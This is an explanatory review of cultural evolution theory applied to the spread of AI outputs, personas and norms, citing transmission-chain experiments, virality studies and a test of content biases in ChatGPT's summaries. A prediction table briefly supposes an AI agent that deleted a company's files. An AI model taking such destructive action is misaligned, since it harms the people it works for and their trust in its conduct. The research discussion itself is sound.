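# Which AI outputs, personas and norms people spread, and whether caution loses out

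## How cultural evolution explains what spreads

Cultural evolution is the study of how socially learned information changes over time. It covers anything people pick up from one another that can affect what they do, such as recipes, slang, religious beliefs, rumours and ways of farming. Several versions of each usually exist at once, and the mix shifts because people learn some versions more readily than others. Anthropologists, psychologists and biologists have used this approach to explain why certain folk tales last and why healers in many societies bled their patients.

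Some researchers who study cultural evolution now apply it to artificial intelligence. People read a lot of text written by AI systems and pass on a little of it. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer may reach strangers, and a model's turn of phrase may enter the speech of people who have never used that model. Cultural evolution offers a way to ask what sort of content spreads like this and what sort doesn't.

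### Culture as a second inheritance

The field's best-known mathematical theory is dual-inheritance theory, named for the two things people inherit, genes and culture. Genes come from parents, while culture can also come from teachers, friends or a stranger's video. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published a mathematical treatment in 1981, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson formalised the theory independently in 1985, according to Dynamics of Living Systems' *Cultural Evolution*, a course text in theoretical biology. The two inheritances affect each other. In most human populations, adults cannot digest milk sugar, but where people kept dairy herds for many generations, genes that let adults digest it became common, which made dairy farming even more beneficial.

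Only the cultural half matters for the spread of AI content. Boyd and Richerson claim that cultural variants (rival versions of the same thing, such as two tellings of one story) become more or less common because people learn selectively. Researchers call this selectiveness "bias", which means only that people don't copy at random, so a bias can be sensible.

A content bias is a tendency to attend to, remember or pass on an item because of what it says. If a neighbour mentions that a new restaurant has forty seats and that a customer found a tooth in the soup, most people will repeat the detail about the tooth. A context bias is a tendency to adopt an item because of who holds it or how many people do, whatever it says. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants who picks the one with a queue outside is following a context bias. The most studied context biases are prestige bias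 (copying admired people) and conformity (copying the majority).

### The arithmetic of selection

Take two rival variants. Let p be the share of people who hold variant 1, so that 1 − p hold variant 2. After one round of learning the new share, p′, is

p′ = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the cultural fitnesses of the two variants, or roughly how many copies each existing instance leaves in the next round. The denominator is the average fitness in the population, so a variant becomes more common exactly when its own fitness is above the average. Fitness in this sense doesn't measure the health or success of the person who holds the variant, so a rumour can have high fitness even if it ruins everyone who believes it. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith (2020), in *Cultural Inheritance in Generalized Darwinism*, define fitness as a coefficient that links a variant's relative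 frequency in one cultural generation to its frequency in the next.

Suppose one person in ten tells an alarming version of a story, so p = 0.10, and each alarming telling leads to 1.2 new ones while each plain telling leads to 1.0. The top of the fraction is 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12 and the bottom is 0.12 + 0.90 × 1.0 = 1.02, so the new share is 0.12 / 1.02, or about 0.118. That rise of less than two percentage points is too small to notice, but if the fitnesses stay the same, the alarming version reaches half the population after about twelve rounds and nine-tenths after about twenty-four.

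Subtracting p from both sides gives the change per round:

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂) / w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness. The product p(1 − p) is tiny when almost nobody or almost everybody holds variant 1, and it peaks at an even split. Spread by selection therefore starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, in an S-shaped curve. *Chapter 3 Biased transmission*, a textbook chapter on simulating culture, gets the same curve from 10,000 simulated individuals. Each one meets a random member of the previous generation and copies variant A one time in ten, but never copies variant B. A starts with one individual in a hundred and ends with all of them. In that simulation the speed depends on the difference between the two copying probabilities, whereas in the formula above only the ratio of w₁ to w₂ counts, so figures from one cannot go straight into the other.

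Context biases fit the same scheme, except that a variant's fitness may depend on how common it is. For conformity, Dynamics of Living Systems gives the approximation p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the share of people who hold the variant, p′ is the next value of that share, and D is the strength of conformity. With D at 0.5, a variant that 60 per cent of people hold rises to 62.4 per cent, and one that 40 per cent hold falls to 37.6 per cent. New variants therefore start at a disadvantage among conformists, however memorable their content.

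All this describes selection without explaining it. If we know only that a post spread, giving it a high w restates that fact. Explaining why it spread requires separate evidence about what people notice, remember and choose to pass on.

### When content changes in the retelling

The formula also assumes that a copy resembles its original. Dan Sperber, a social and cognitive scientist, doubts that this holds for much of culture. People who retell a joke seldom repeat it word for word. They rebuild it from what they understood and remember, so their version differs. Random changes would soon make the joke unrecognisable, but if many people change it in the same direction, their versions gather around a stable form, which Sperber calls a cultural attractor. In *Cultural Attractors* (2011), Sperber proposed that the "meme", Richard Dawkins's unit of cultural copying, needs at least to be supplemented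 with this concept. Supporters of cultural attraction point to forms that recur in places with little contact, such as similar colour vocabularies, or portraits whose sitters look straight at the viewer.

Attraction alone can also spread the alarming version of the story. In this example, that version again starts at 10 per cent, but both versions now lead to equally many retellings, so there is no selection. Instead, tellers turn one plain version in twenty into an alarming one. After one round, the alarming share is 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.145, a gain of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 under selection. The alarming version again reaches half the population in about twelve rounds, but this time its share rises fastest at the start and more slowly each round after that.

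Complete records would let us tell the two processes apart, but records are rarely complete. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, built a model in which each individual holds a trait with a value from 0 to 100, starting near 10. Newcomers pick either the highest available value or one at random, then alter it, with or without an upward bias. Either selective picking or the upward bias was enough on its own to drive the trait to the top. The spread of a word, tool or belief is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people selected it. Even an S-shaped curve does not show that they did, since processes other than biased copying can produce one.

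The Californian school, which emphasizes selection, and the Parisian school, which emphasizes attraction, have long disagreed about how much weight each process deserves. Gabora (2013), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, belongs to neither school and rejects selection models of culture outright. Gabora argues that natural selection works in biology because organisms don't pass on most of what they acquire during their lives, whereas people do pass on the changes they make to an idea while thinking it through, and these changes accumulate so fast that they outweigh the slower effect of selection. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, had already answered a related complaint, that ideas are too fluid to count as gene-like units, by pointing out that evolutionary models of culture don't need such units. Their reply doesn't answer Gabora's point about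 speed.

Mesoudi argues that selection matters more in some domains of culture and transformation matters more in others, and this view suits AI content well. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is an exact copy, so the selection formula applies to it directly. An employee who tells a colleague roughly what the chatbot advised is reconstructing the content, so attraction can change it. Digital copies are not always exact either. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, cites an analysis of Facebook memes from 2009 to 2011, when users had to copy and paste text by hand. One slogan about health care appeared word for word more than 470,000 times. On average, though, 11 copies in 100 differed from the original, and some users had deliberately turned the slogan into a joke about beer or a complaint about taxes.

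### Following a story down a chain

Researchers study retelling with transmission chains, an experimental version of the telephone game. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, ran a typical one online with 1,080 participants. The starting stories were five or six sentences long, and each had two versions that differed in a single detail. In one story, an infectious disease breaks out in a fictional American hospital. One version traces the outbreak to contaminated faeces in the toilets, while in the other the disease can spread by touch.

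The first participant read one version and then, on a new screen, rewrote it as if retelling it to a friend. The second participant read only that rewriting and rewrote it in turn, and the third did the same with the second's. Coders then checked every text for nine to eleven facts from the original, such as the name of the disease, the country and the number of cases. Each version of each story went through sixty separate chains. All chains lose information, so the two versions have to be compared. The version with the arresting detail lost less than the neutral one when the detail was negative or threatening, but not when it was disgusting.

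The method isolates memory and rewording by taking away choice. Participants must read what the experimenter gives them and pass it on. Outside the laboratory, people skip most of what they see and repeat little of the rest. Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, Maggots, Poodles and Rats*, an experimental study of urban legends, therefore split transmission into three phases. In choosing to receive, people decide whether to read a story. In encoding and retrieving, they take it in and later reproduce it, which is the phase an ordinary chain measures. In choosing to transmit, they decide whether to pass it on.

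An item's fitness depends on all three phases. Suppose 40 out of 100 people open a frightening headline, half of those retain the gist, and a tenth of those who retain it pass it on. Two people have then spread the headline. If only 20 out of 100 open a useful tip, but half of those retain it and a fifth of those who retain it pass it on, two people have spread the tip as well. A researcher who measured only what people open would wrongly conclude that the headline spreads more.

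The phases also separate retelling from sharing. Retelling means reproducing content in one's own words, from memory or by summarising. Sharing means choosing to pass an item on unchanged, as with a repost, and requires only willingness, not memory or even understanding. Social media data often record engagement, a broader measure that combines reactions, comments and shares. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a bias found in a transmission chain also affects sharing, but this still has to be tested.

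Language models have their own tendencies when they rewrite text, separate from people's preferences. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) passed a story along a chain of 50 copies of a language model, each of which received the previous copy's story and an instruction. The text stayed close to one form from about the 14th step to the 41st, which suggests an attractor, and the word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain. They present the result as preliminary, and because no people took part, it doesn't show whether readers would have repeated the story.

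### Where AI enters

*Machine culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), supplied the framework that most later work on the subject uses. The paper defines machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines" and finds that machines play a role in all three parts of the evolutionary process, which are variation (the supply of new variants), transmission and selection.

Their clearest case of a machine producing a variant comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game it played a move that it estimated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. Professional play had hardly improved since 1950, but it improved abruptly after the match, partly because players adopted the program's moves and partly because they began to find moves that neither they nor the program had played before.

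Models relay culture when they answer questions using what people have written, or when they act as AI intermediaries, which summarise and rewrite a text before it reaches a reader. An intermediary can preserve content that people would have forgotten, but it can also distort that content, since models reproduce biases in their training text. Brinkmann and colleagues list a bias for negative and threat-related information among these, so a model's output may already contain a human content bias.

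Algorithms select what people see online. A feed that ranks posts by popularity works much like a context bias, while a recommender that looks for items similar to those a user liked before works more like a content bias. People also select AI models and shape their behaviour. During training, human raters compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones raters prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Later, customers choose among the finished products. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) treat both the raters' and the customers' choices as cultural selection acting on AI. This selection happens before anyone shares an output. If raters mark down a certain tone, for example, the model seldom uses it, so people have few chances to repost it.

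*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports an argument by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models work more like markets, bureaucracies or the printing press than like intelligent agents, because they summarise and reorganise what people have made and lose some of it along the way. If that is right, a chatbot is poorly described as one more player in a game of telephone. A widely used model is part of very many chains at once, so a small habit in its wording is repeated in all of them.

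### What can spread, and how sure it sounds

Three things can spread from an AI system, each in a different way. The simplest is a single output, such as an answer, an image or a false claim, which people can share unchanged. A persona is a recognisable character that a model shows across conversations, so a screenshot shows only a sample of it. For the persona itself to spread, somebody has to reproduce it, for instance by copying the instructions that brought it out or by training another model to behave the same way. A norm or habit is a way of doing things, such as a stock phrase, a problem-solving strategy or a rule about when to trust an answer, and it spreads only if people learn it.

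*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) studied a habit of this last kind in the laboratory. It followed 30 small populations through five generations of eight members each. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines. Strategies that the machines found outlasted the machines' presence, provided that people seldom discovered them unaided but could easily learn and teach them. The strategies did not have to be alarming or funny to spread, so we can infer little from this finding about which chatbot answers people will repost, or from repost counts about which working methods they will adopt.

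Using the selection formula also requires deciding which variants compete with each other. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith count a variant's frequency only among its relevant alternatives, since a style of piano playing does not compete with a style of cooking. An AI-made post competes with the other posts in a feed, and a persona competes with other personas. The habit of qualifying every answer competes with the habit of answering without qualifications.

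Caution and calibration are easily confused. Cautious content hedges, qualifies or declines, and a hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "may" or "probably". Calibrated content expresses confidence that matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches "about 70 per cent sure" to every answer. If 70 of the answers are right, the model is calibrated. If 95 are right, it is cautious and badly calibrated, because its stated confidence is too low. A model that states 100 well-known facts without qualification, and gets them all right, is calibrated but not cautious.

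Han and colleagues ask under what conditions selection would favour "cautious vs overconfident" agents. This pairing leaves out calibrated agents, which sound hesitant on hard questions and blunt on easy ones, although the proposed models would represent an agent's confidence and its readiness to abstain. The omission matters because different biases can act on caution and calibration. Readers can see a hedge in a single sentence, so a content bias against hedges is at least possible. They can see calibration only over many answers that somebody has checked, so they can favour it mainly through a context bias, by preferring sources with good records. Hedges can also be lost in retelling without anyone preferring the bolder version, as when "probably safe" becomes "safe" and a calibrated claim becomes an overconfident one.

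This leads to four views of what determines which AI outputs, personas and norms spread. The first is that people's content biases decide, so alarming, social and emotional AI output should spread furthest. The second is that people pass on whatever serves their goals, such as a good reputation or standing in a group, and that platforms reward some goals more than others. The third is that AI intermediaries tone down content when they summarise and rewrite it, so much of the vivid material never reaches the people who would have spread it. The fourth is that the decisive selection happens earlier, in training and in the market, where raters, developers and customers determine which outputs and personas exist for people to share.

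## The case that human biases favour alarming, social and emotional AI output

On the first of the four views, AI output spreads for the same reasons that rumours and folk tales do, because people's content biases do not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the text. A chatbot's warning that a houseplant is poisonous should therefore spread further than its advice on watering the same plant.

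On this view, people can spread a chatbot's alarming, social or emotional output without admiring or trusting the chatbot. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) reviews an experiment by Berl and colleagues in which participants retold stories they had heard in high-prestige or low-prestige regional accents. The kind of content had a larger effect than the accent's prestige on how faithfully participants retold the stories.

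The view does not require large effects, because small advantages multiply across the three phases of transmission. If people are 10 per cent more likely to read an alarming answer than a plain one, 10 per cent more likely to remember it once they have read it, and 10 per cent more likely to pass it on once they remember it, the alarming answer has a fitness advantage of 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331. If one version in ten is alarming at the start, alarming versions become the majority after eight rounds, compared with twenty-four if the advantage exists in only one phase. The same calculation can also produce the opposite result. If people are 20 per cent less likely to pass the alarming answer on, the product is 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.968, and the alarming version slowly disappears even though people are more likely to read and remember it.

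### Other people's business

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) tested whether information about people survives retelling better than other information. They expected that it would, based on the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved greater intelligence mainly to cope with life in complicated groups, and less to cope with problems such as finding food. If so, people should be especially good at remembering who did what to whom.

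Researchers ran two experiments, each with ten chains of four people, using four kinds of text. *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015) explains the categories. Gossip involved intense relationships, such as an illicit affair, while everyday social information involved ordinary dealings, such as someone receiving directions. The other two kinds described one person acting alone and the physical environment. The researchers divided each text into propositions, or single statements of fact, and counted how many each participant reproduced. Participants reproduced more of both kinds of social text than of the non-social kinds. They reproduced everyday social information as well as gossip, so the researchers concluded that what matters is whether a text involves an interaction, not how sensational the interaction is.

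There is reason to doubt that last conclusion. In *mesoudi2006_reanalysis.R*, a published script that reruns the analysis with newer statistical models, gossip did better than everyday social information in the second experiment when only correctly recalled propositions were counted. *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), a master's dissertation from the University of Edinburgh, partly repeated the study. Its participants recalled gossip far more accurately than the ordinary social story, but recall did not clearly differ between social and non-social stories overall. Surprise and high stakes may therefore explain some of the effect that the original study attributed to social content. If so, people are likely to recall a chatbot's answer about a minister's affair better than its answer about the minister's seating plan.

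Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn compared social content with survival content, using urban legends of about 90 words and a control text about how Cheddar Gorge in England formed. In chains with 60 participants, people recalled every type of legend more accurately than the control, and legends with social content more accurately than legends only about survival. Another 30 participants ranked headlines by how much they wanted to read the story, and stories by how much they wanted to pass them on. The types of legend did not differ in either ranking. However, the ranking task included no neutral text, so participants might still have preferred both types to one.

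In a study described by Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, McGuigan and Cubillo (2013) came closer to ordinary conversation by letting ten- and eleven-year-olds talk freely. The researchers first told two children in each of two groups one piece of social information and one piece of general knowledge. The children passed on the social information more often.

### Bad news and doubtful details

In *The sky is falling* (2017), Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues had 92 chains of four people (368 participants) pass along a story about a young woman flying to Australia. Some events were plainly good, such as an upgrade to business class, and some were bad, such as a seat near a man with a nasty cold. Others were ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it.

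In Bebbington and colleagues' study, bad events survived better than good ones as a story passed down a chain of people, and people increasingly turned ambiguous events into bad ones. This second result is an example of cultural attraction, because people changed the story in a consistent direction instead of just keeping some parts and dropping others. The usual evolutionary explanation is that dangers often have to be dealt with at once, whereas opportunities can wait, so individuals who gave priority to bad news did better on average. The researchers also tried to make some participants more anxious, expecting this to strengthen the effect, but it made no difference.

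In a discussion hosted by Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), researcher Piers Kelly asked what would have happened if participants had been told the story was true. Kelly pointed out that fiction needs problems to make a plot, whereas a true report can be boring. This matters for AI content because people who repeat a chatbot's answer usually present it as something the chatbot really produced.

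Grigorian and Ngoh's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* describes experiments by Melumad, Meyer and Kim (2021) in which people summarised news for one another in sequence. Over successive retellings, the summaries lost facts, gained opinions and became more negative, even when the original contained nothing negative. These changes were strongest when retellers thought they knew more than their audience. The shift towards negativity could also reverse, with retellers emphasising the good details about a product when those were the surprising ones.

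That reversal fits *Chicken tumours and a fishy revenge*, in which 120 people retold urban legends in chains of three. Legends that aroused strong emotion survived better than milder ones, and it made no difference whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Bebbington and colleagues' finding may still be compatible with this one, because they put good and bad events in the same story, while the legends were separate stories. It may be that strong emotion helps a whole story survive, and that bad details tend to outlast good ones within it.

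### Threats and disgust

Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer (2018) suspected that the advantage belongs to warnings of danger rather than to bad news in general. According to an account of the study by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), they wrote eight-sentence descriptions of products such as hair dye and running shoes. In each description, two sentences mentioned a danger, two mentioned some other drawback and four were neutral. Twenty-five people each chose seven sentences to pass on, the next twenty-five chose six of those, and so on for five rounds. Participants did not have to memorise the text, so their choices reflected preference rather than memory.

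Sentences about danger lasted longest, even when the researchers called the danger rare or put its probability at 2 per cent. When the descriptions also included benefits that were 95 per cent likely, the dangers again lasted longest, with the benefits close behind. In a separate test, participants asked to hear more about the unlikely dangers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for other drawbacks and 34 per cent for likely benefits.

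The abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), traces the preference to evolved systems for detecting threats and managing errors. Error management is the idea that when one mistake is much more harmful than another, it is better to make the less harmful one more often. If a sprained ankle is a hundred times as bad as the trouble of checking a shoe strap, a warning about the strap is worth heeding whenever the chance of a sprain is above 1 per cent. Giving warnings may also benefit the speaker. In Boyer and Parren's *Threat-related information suggests competence*, participants compared two sources, only one of which mentioned a danger, and according to Stubbersfield's review, they judged that source more competent.

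Blaine and Boyer's design is closer to online sharing than a memory test is, but it required everyone to pass something on, so it shows which sentences people would drop first but not whether they would have sent any. When Acerbi let people decline to share a story, threat-related stories had no reliable advantage.

Disgust has a similar explanation, since people who recoiled from rotten food and bodily waste caught fewer diseases. Eriksson and Coultas wrote more and less disgusting versions of urban legends and had participants pass them from person to person in two kinds of chain. Participants recalled the story in one kind, and chose what to read and what to pass along in the other. The more disgusting versions lasted longer in both.

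The bias towards disgusting content is the least well supported of these biases. Stubbersfield's review describes a later study in which an American sample again preferred to share disgusting stories, but an Indian sample preferred stories that evoked happiness or surprise and did not remember the disgusting ones better. Acerbi's British participants also showed no advantage for disgusting content when retelling a story. Acerbi suggests this may be because both versions of the story described a disease outbreak, so even the supposedly neutral one could have evoked disgust.

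### Impossible things and moral judgements

People also remember ideas that break a few basic assumptions about what kind of thing something is, which psychologists call minimally counterintuitive. A ghost, for example, thinks and wants like a person but walks through walls. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes transmission chains by Barrett and Nyhof in which these ideas survived better than ordinary or merely bizarre ones. Too many violations spoil the effect. In a study by Norenzayan and colleagues, people best remembered lists with a few counterintuitive items among mostly ordinary ones.

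One proposed reason people remember counterintuitive ideas is that an intelligent creature should remember events that break its expectations but make sense afterwards, because it can learn from them. A program that reports loneliness is a good candidate for this bias, because it attaches a human feeling to a machine. One reason for caution is that, according to Stubbersfield's review, counterintuitive ideas are common in traditional folk tales but rare in urban legends and online fake news, where other kinds of attention-grabbing content are more prominent.

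Laboratory evidence gives little support to the idea that people remember moral outrage especially well. *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'* (Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues, 2019) tested whether retelling favours moral content in general, morally bad content or morally good content. It found no general advantage for moral content, but morally good content did survive retelling better. The case that people favour moral condemnation therefore rests on field data.

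### What people open and share online

Evidence from human-made content outside the laboratory partly supports this view but also raises several problems for it. Stubbersfield reviews a 1991 experiment in which Walker and Blaine planted rumours on an American college campus. The negative rumours spread more widely than the positive one. People passed the rumours on by word of mouth, so the result concerns retelling rather than online sharing.

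In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2012) studied which of almost 7,000 *New York Times* articles made the newspaper's most-emailed list. Articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to appear on it, and articles that evoked sadness were less likely. An increase of one standard deviation in the anger an article evoked was associated with 34 per cent higher odds of making the list. Berger and Milkman attributed the pattern to arousal, the bodily state of being stirred up, which anger and awe raise and sadness lowers. But positive articles did better than negative ones overall, so the study supports the "emotional" part of the view more than the "alarming" part. The arousal explanation is also uncertain, since Stubbersfield cites later work by de León and Trilling in which people sometimes shared sad political news more than news that angered them.

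In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady and colleagues (2017) analysed about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that express both a moral judgement and a feeling, such as "shameful". Each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion. Negative words of this kind spread more in tweets about climate change, while positive ones spread more in tweets about same-sex marriage.

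The main objection, made by Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, is that almost any feature of a tweet may correlate with retweets in a very large, noisy dataset. To show this, they built a deliberately absurd rival model, "XYZ contagion", which predicts retweets from how many times the letters X, Y and Z appear. They fitted both models under many different analytical choices and tested them on unseen data, where the moral contagion model did no better than XYZ contagion.

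Brady and Van Bavel (2021) replied with a preregistered replication, with the analysis fixed in advance, and a meta-analysis pooling the available studies. Both found a positive association, somewhat smaller than the original 20 per cent. These results make it unlikely that the first finding was a fluke of one dataset. They cannot show that the words caused the retweets, because people who write angry moral tweets may also have more active followers or tweet at more contentious moments. An experiment that changed only the words would provide much stronger evidence of causation.

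Such experiments exist for headlines. The website Upworthy used to show visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story and keep the one that drew the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which people had seen more than 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while positive words lowered it. Since the average click rate was about 1.5 per cent, one more negative word brought in three or four extra clicks for every 10,000 showings. The effect on a single reader is tiny, but the extra clicks are useful to a publisher with millions of readers. A click shows only that someone chose to read a story, and the study did not measure whether readers passed the stories on.

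Among the studies of sharing that Stubbersfield reviews, several found that negative tweets about political events spread better, while others found that people shared positive news more. In Ferrara and Yang's (2015) data, negative tweets collected retweets faster, but positive ones collected more in total and reached more people. A random sample of 260 urban legends evoked amusement most often and anger least often. These findings suggest that positive and amusing AI output would spread too, not only output that frightens or angers people.

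### What ChatGPT kept in January 2023

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested whether a model that rewrites text has the same biases as people. They took the material from five human experiments, including those of Mesoudi, Bebbington and Blaine and their colleagues, and gave it to the version of ChatGPT publicly available on 9 January 2023, with its default settings.

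The prompt asked the model to "summarize this story making sure to make it shorter" and allowed it to leave out information if necessary. The model then summarized its own summary using the same prompt, and did so once more with the second summary. Each experiment had five of these three-step chains. Coders checked which details of the original remained. The consumer reports from Blaine and Boyer's study needed a slightly different set-up, in which the summary was meant to help a friend who wanted to buy the product.

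The analysis compared the proportion of each kind of detail that survived, allowing for differences across steps and across chains. A coefficient of 0.117 therefore means that this proportion was 11.7 percentage points higher for one kind of detail than for the other.

| Material | Comparison | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Story of a married couple's dinner party | Details that fit gender stereotypes, against details that do not | 0.058 |
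| Flight to Australia | Negative events, against positive events | 0.117 |
| Flight to Australia | Ambiguous events resolved negatively, against other outcomes | 0.183 |
| Story about a student | Social information, against non-social information | 0.321 |
| Consumer reports | Threats, against other negative and neutral statements | 0.523 |
| Consumer reports, leaving out threats | Negative statements, against neutral statements | 0.070 |
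| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social and biologically impossible content, against other content | 0.076 |

All seven differences were statistically significant and in the same direction as in people. Their sizes can't be used to rank the biases, because each bias was tested with different material. The largest difference, the preference for threats, could also reflect sensible editing. A competent adviser shortening a report on running shoes for a friend would keep the sentence about sprained ankles and cut the one about how the shoes analyse a runner's stride. Acerbi and Stubbersfield themselves call this preference possibly functional.

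Acerbi and Stubbersfield report two departures from the human results. First, ChatGPT kept gossip better than everyday social information, whereas Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar had found no difference. Given the Edinburgh dissertation and the reanalysis of that study, this may not be a departure. Second, ChatGPT favoured details that fit gender stereotypes from the first step of the chain. In Kashima's original experiment (2000), people early in the chain remembered surprising details better, such as the wife going out for drinks with friends before the dinner, and stereotyped details were retained better only further along. People can have one bias in memory and another when they try to make themselves understood, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a model's bias can come only from its training material.

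The most ambitious version of this case holds that people have for centuries kept and copied writing that suited their biases, so the text used to train models is already rich in threats, gossip and bad news. A model trained on it favours the same content in its summaries, and readers favour it again when they decide what to remember and repeat. In *Human-like content biases in Large Language Models*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Stubbersfield and Acerbi warned that this could lead people to overestimate threats and make misinformation more appealing. They also thought the bias would be hard to spot because human readers share it.

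The experiment tested only the middle of this loop. Nobody read ChatGPT's summaries and decided whether to pass them on, and the model did not select what it received or transmitted. Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not trace the biases to particular training data either. They also note that they used only one prompt, that the effect of small changes in its wording can't be predicted, and that most of the experiments relied on a single story. The model made most of its changes in the first summary and then largely repeated itself, so one summary is enough to produce the bias, but the later steps add little independent evidence. Five runs of one model on one story are fairly good evidence of how that model treats that story, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat others.

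The most important limit is the age of the model. Acerbi and Stubbersfield warned that their results might not hold for later versions of ChatGPT. They still thought it plausible that those versions would keep most of the biases, because developers were unlikely to see a bias towards gossip or threats as harmful and train it away. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but developers have since changed both the models and how they train them. The coefficients are therefore best treated as a measurement of one product in one month, although the part of the argument about human biases does not depend on them.

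### Which AI outputs should spread

The view makes predictions that field data can contradict. Each prediction compares two AI outputs matched as closely as possible in length, source and topic, because a very funny recipe could easily spread further than a dull warning. Stubbersfield's review finds the most consistent evidence for threat and negativity biases in attention and memory, and weaker evidence when people choose what to pass on. It finds good evidence at all these stages for a bias towards strongly arousing content. The predictions about threats and bad news are therefore more likely to hold when someone describes an AI answer to a friend from memory than when someone reposts a screenshot.

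| Expected to spread | Expected not to spread | Bias behind the prediction | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's warning that a common hair dye can burn the scalp | Its explanation of how the dye works | Threat | The advantage may vanish when people are free to share nothing |
| A story about an AI agent that deleted a company's files | A story about the same agent finishing its work on time | Negativity | People share positive news more in some studies |
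| An AI-written rumour about a named politician's affair | An AI-written summary of the same politician's transport plan | Social information, especially gossip | Surprise and high stakes may explain part of the effect |
| An answer that condemns a named company as shameful | An answer that lists the company's products | Moral-emotional language | The field evidence is correlational, and retelling favoured the morally good |
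| A chatbot's statement that it is lonely between conversations | Its statement of when its training data ends | Minimally counterintuitive content | Such content is rare in modern legends and fake news |
| An absurd answer that makes people laugh, or an image that fills them with awe | A competent answer or image that stirs no feeling | Emotional arousal | Sad content sometimes spreads as well as angry content |
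| An answer about insect parts in chocolate | An answer about the cocoa content of chocolate | Disgust | The effect failed in an Indian sample and in a British one |
| An AI-written story in which the wife cooks for her husband's boss | The same story with the roles reversed | Stereotype consistency | People may remember the reversed version better at first |

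## The case that sharers' goals and platforms decide what spreads

On the second of the four views, what spreads online depends less on what readers find striking than on what posters hope to gain by sharing it, such as a reputation for good judgement or a group's approval. Someone who asks a chatbot about an embarrassing rash may remember the answer for years but never post it, because the screenshot would also show the question.

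The view applies mainly to sharing. People can retell only what they remember, whatever their motives, but motives have much more influence on what they repost.

### The same stories, retold and shared

Studies of retelling and studies of sharing usually use different material, which could explain why their results differ. In 2022 Acerbi avoided this problem by asking another 1,200 people whether they would share the three stories from the retelling chains. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and half imagined posting to friends on their favourite network. Everyone saw one story about something negative, one about a threat and one about something disgusting, each in either its arresting or its neutral version.

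| Content of the arresting version | Retelling: coefficient | Sharing anonymously: odds ratio | Sharing with friends: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.126 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| Threat | 0.098 | 1.26 (not significant) | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Disgust | 0.040 (not significant) | 0.69 | 0.94 (not significant) |

The retelling column shows how much higher the proportion of surviving facts was for the arresting version. The other two columns give odds ratios converted from Acerbi's coefficients, where 1 means that people were equally willing to share both versions. Negative content had an advantage in both retelling and sharing, threats had one only in retelling, and disgust had none in either. Anonymous posters preferred the version without the disgusting detail, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

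The result for threats is uncertain. Calculated from the p-value, the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio in anonymous sharing is about 0.9 to 1.8, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one almost as large as that of negative content. Acerbi ran every experiment twice, and the results across both runs are a firmer sign that retelling and sharing differ. With each run counted separately, the arresting version did better in four of six retelling comparisons but only two of twelve sharing comparisons.

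People usually chose not to share. Those posting anonymously shared on 482 of 1,800 occasions (27 per cent), and those posting to friends on 322 of 1,800 (18 per cent). Acerbi suggests that the stories had little personal relevance, and that people posting to friends may also have worried about their reputation.

Concern for reputation fits how much people shared, but not which stories they chose. If it had guided those choices, the preference for one version over the other should have changed when friends were watching, but for negative content it hardly did. The reluctance to share disgusting content appeared among anonymous posters, who had no reputation to protect. So the experiment supports the claim that sharing differs from retelling, but gives little evidence that reputation explains the difference.

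The design also limits what anyone can conclude about particular biases. Acerbi used only one story for each bias, in two versions that differed in a single detail. This gives a clean comparison within each story but makes the biases hard to compare with each other, because one detail may have been stronger than another. When Acerbi checked how people rated the stories, the gap between the arresting and neutral versions was widest for the negative story, which may partly explain why negative content did best.

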